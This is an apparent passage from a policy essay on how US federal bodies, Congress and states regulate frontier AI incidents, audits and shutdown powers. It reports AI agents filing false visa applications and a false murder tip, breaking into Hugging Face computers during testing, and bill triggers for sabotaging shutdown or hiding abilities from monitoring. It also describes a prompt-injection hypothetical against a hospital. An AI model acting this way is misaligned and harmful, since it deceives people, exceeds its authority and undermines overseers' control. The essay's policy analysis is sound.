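The US federal government has asked for more than the states require, but no comparable law backs its requests. On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Later that month, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had filed visa applications and a false murder tip, the Force said reporting incidents and repairing the harm were a national security duty and "not optional".

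RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the Force would not tolerate late reports but named no penalties for them. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports no explanation of how officials would monitor compliance. As far as public reports show, the Force has not cited a statute that makes the duty binding.

Clayton's remarks suggest that reporting is not yet mandatory. On 17 October he said the Force was considering requiring it, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force has 120 days from its creation, or until about 1 February 2027, to send Trump its recommendations. A company may still find the demand hard to ignore, because another of the Force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which does not need to prove intent.

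The government's most detailed statement is a set of ten voluntary practices that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two federal security agencies published on 16 October. It defines an "SI control incident" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's current term for AI) as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

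The agent in the March 2027 example would clearly have caused a control incident, which does not require a death or a billion-dollar loss. Under the practices, a developer should shut down the affected agents, preserve the evidence and tell the victim. It should not restart until it has checked that its monitors and shutdown mechanisms work and that the new controls would have caught the incident. OpenAI did not do enough of this before it resumed testing on 7 July. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a run starts or resumes. In July, this step might have brought the message board to their attention.

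The definition of a control incident has a gap. If somebody plants text on a web page that tricks an agent into attacking a hospital, the attack counts as instructed under the practices, so it is not a control incident. The distinction helps an investigator look for the cause, but the harm to the hospital is the same.

The practices are voluntary. National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, so a victim could cite them in a negligence case. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, proposes that countries agree on a short common record of serious near-misses, covering what the agent was told to do, which limit it crossed and how its operators contained it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to extend its general incident guidance to AI malfunctions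 and other unintended actions.

### Two bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House in July, would make developers keep the ability to restrict or shut down their models. According to Anadolu Agency, it would cover AI systems that took more than $100m of computing to develop, if the company also earned at least $500m a year from them. The Department of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order in several situations:

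- An AI system's unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100m of economic damage.
- It sabotages an instruction to shut down, or hides its abilities or actions from monitoring.
- It pursues a goal that its developer never intended.

An order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first limit a model's users or computing power. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20m a day. The bill also gives companies 15 days to report an incident. This procedure is a clear improvement on the unexplained order against Fable 5 in June.

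OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted the bill, but Anadolu Agency notes that the break-in might not have triggered the bill's emergency powers, which generally exclude structured testing. Some exclusion makes sense, because good tests are designed to provoke bad behaviour and officials should not shut down a model each time one succeeds. But if the exclusion still applied after the agent had entered someone else's computers, the March 2027 victim would be unprotected.

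The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, is broader. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that it would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review. Its obligations vary with what a system can do. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover unreleased models, though one $5m break-in would probably not justify using it.

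The original version would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. Instead, his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has been rewriting the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her version would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

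Neither bill had become law by 1 December. Since the November elections, House members from both parties have launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and investigate the causes of AI incidents. It can advise Congress but has no power over companies. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and the new Congress meets in January. They could pass a bill through the House without Republican votes, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, an override would need votes from up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

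### Misuse, loss of control and competition

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon, commits a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's control. The first is a misuse risk and the other two are mostly accident risks. The definition does not include competition that pushes every developer to test less. The European code of practice gives special attention to four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include harm to society as a whole, so a regulator could apply it to other risks.

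*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a leading proposal for independent audits, has a similar gap. Its four risk categories are intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. The last overlaps with structural risk, but none covers competition between developers. This omission is understandable because an auditor inspects one company at a time. Two petrol stations could each pass an audit of their pricing software while the two programs together kept prices high.

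The laws may still reduce structural risk indirectly. In the developers' prisoner's dilemma, a testing duty that costs both sides the same makes caution less of a disadvantage. New York's law applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, so a foreign company that sells there cannot easily escape it. But a $1m fine is too small to stop developers from racing for a lead worth billions.

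These laws also don't cover most smaller harms. An unfair welfare algorithm would rarely involve a frontier model, and a single suicide falls far below the threshold for catastrophic risk.

### Who checks the developer

A regulator will usually know less about a model than the people who built it. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a criticism that a federal scheme for classified AI tests under Executive Order 14409 lacks outside parties with the technical expertise to catch errors. The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a public body can acquire such expertise, but few governments have a similar institution.

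From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent private auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and published report. DLA Piper adds that the auditor must receive all the necessary materials. It also reports that Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system.

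The main limitation is that the developer writes much of what the auditor checks. A company that promises very little in its framework can pass more easily than one that promises a lot and falls short. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may not want to lose the customer. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, rules against shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body that audits the auditors. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit if audits became compulsory. This is a reason to test their proposals carefully, but the conflicts of interest they warn about are real.

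They also describe four levels of assurance, and they say the top two aren't yet feasible. At the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out significant deception. An audit in 2028 may therefore catch a careless company more reliably than a dishonest one, which is still useful if most developers mean well.

Employees can supply some of the information inspectors lack. California forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, if those employees are responsible for handling critical risks. New York's law has no equivalent protection, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

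### Cost, capture and rules that age

Nobody appears to have published a measured cost of complying with any of these laws. The nearest figures are for voluntary safety work, such as the extra 20% of computing that OpenAI used to monitor a model. As far as public reports show, neither California nor the European Commission has fined a frontier developer under these rules, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in effect. California's first anonymised summary of incidents is due from January 2027, and New York's is due a year later.

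The worry about small firms is weaker than it would be for a general licensing law. If compliance cost $20m a year, a company with $500m in revenue would spend 4% of it, and most companies with less revenue would have only light duties or none. In California, a smaller developer that trains a frontier model must still publish basic information and report critical incidents, but the state's civil penalties apply only to large developers. New York charges large developers for the cost of running its new office.

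Separate state laws do add paperwork. A serious incident could require reports to California, New York and Illinois, so in practice companies will follow the 72-hour deadline. Each state lets equivalent federal rules replace at least some of its own. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that in Illinois, federal rules could replace the audit requirements as well as the incident-reporting ones. No equivalent federal law exists yet.

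Large companies may also shape the rules. My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators amended SB 315 to address concerns from Anthropic, among others, about auditors' qualifications and how confidential information would be protected. They also postponed a start date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits. Some of these changes may be sensible, since developers know what an audit involves, and the bill kept its audits, which neither of the other states requires. I would be more worried if companies had persuaded legislators to remove the audits or to make the rules too expensive for new competitors to enter.

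Technical thresholds become outdated. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a quarter of that in two years. It would then fall below the state thresholds while being just as dangerous. California asks its technology department to recommend new definitions every year, but legislators have to adopt them. Letting companies write their own frameworks keeps the detailed rules current, but it also lets them decide how strict to be.

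Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as a company changes its model or the software around it. They recommend new reviews after major releases and serious incidents, along with automated monitoring. A yearly audit in Illinois could miss several new models.

Other critics would regulate the uses of AI rather than the models. This works well for the Dutch benefits office, where the harm depended on how officials used a risk score, and the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as welfare decisions. It works less well for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses, because one test by the developer may find a fault that every customer would otherwise have to discover separately. Rules for customers also would not have helped Hugging Face, because only testers were using the research model that did most of the damage.
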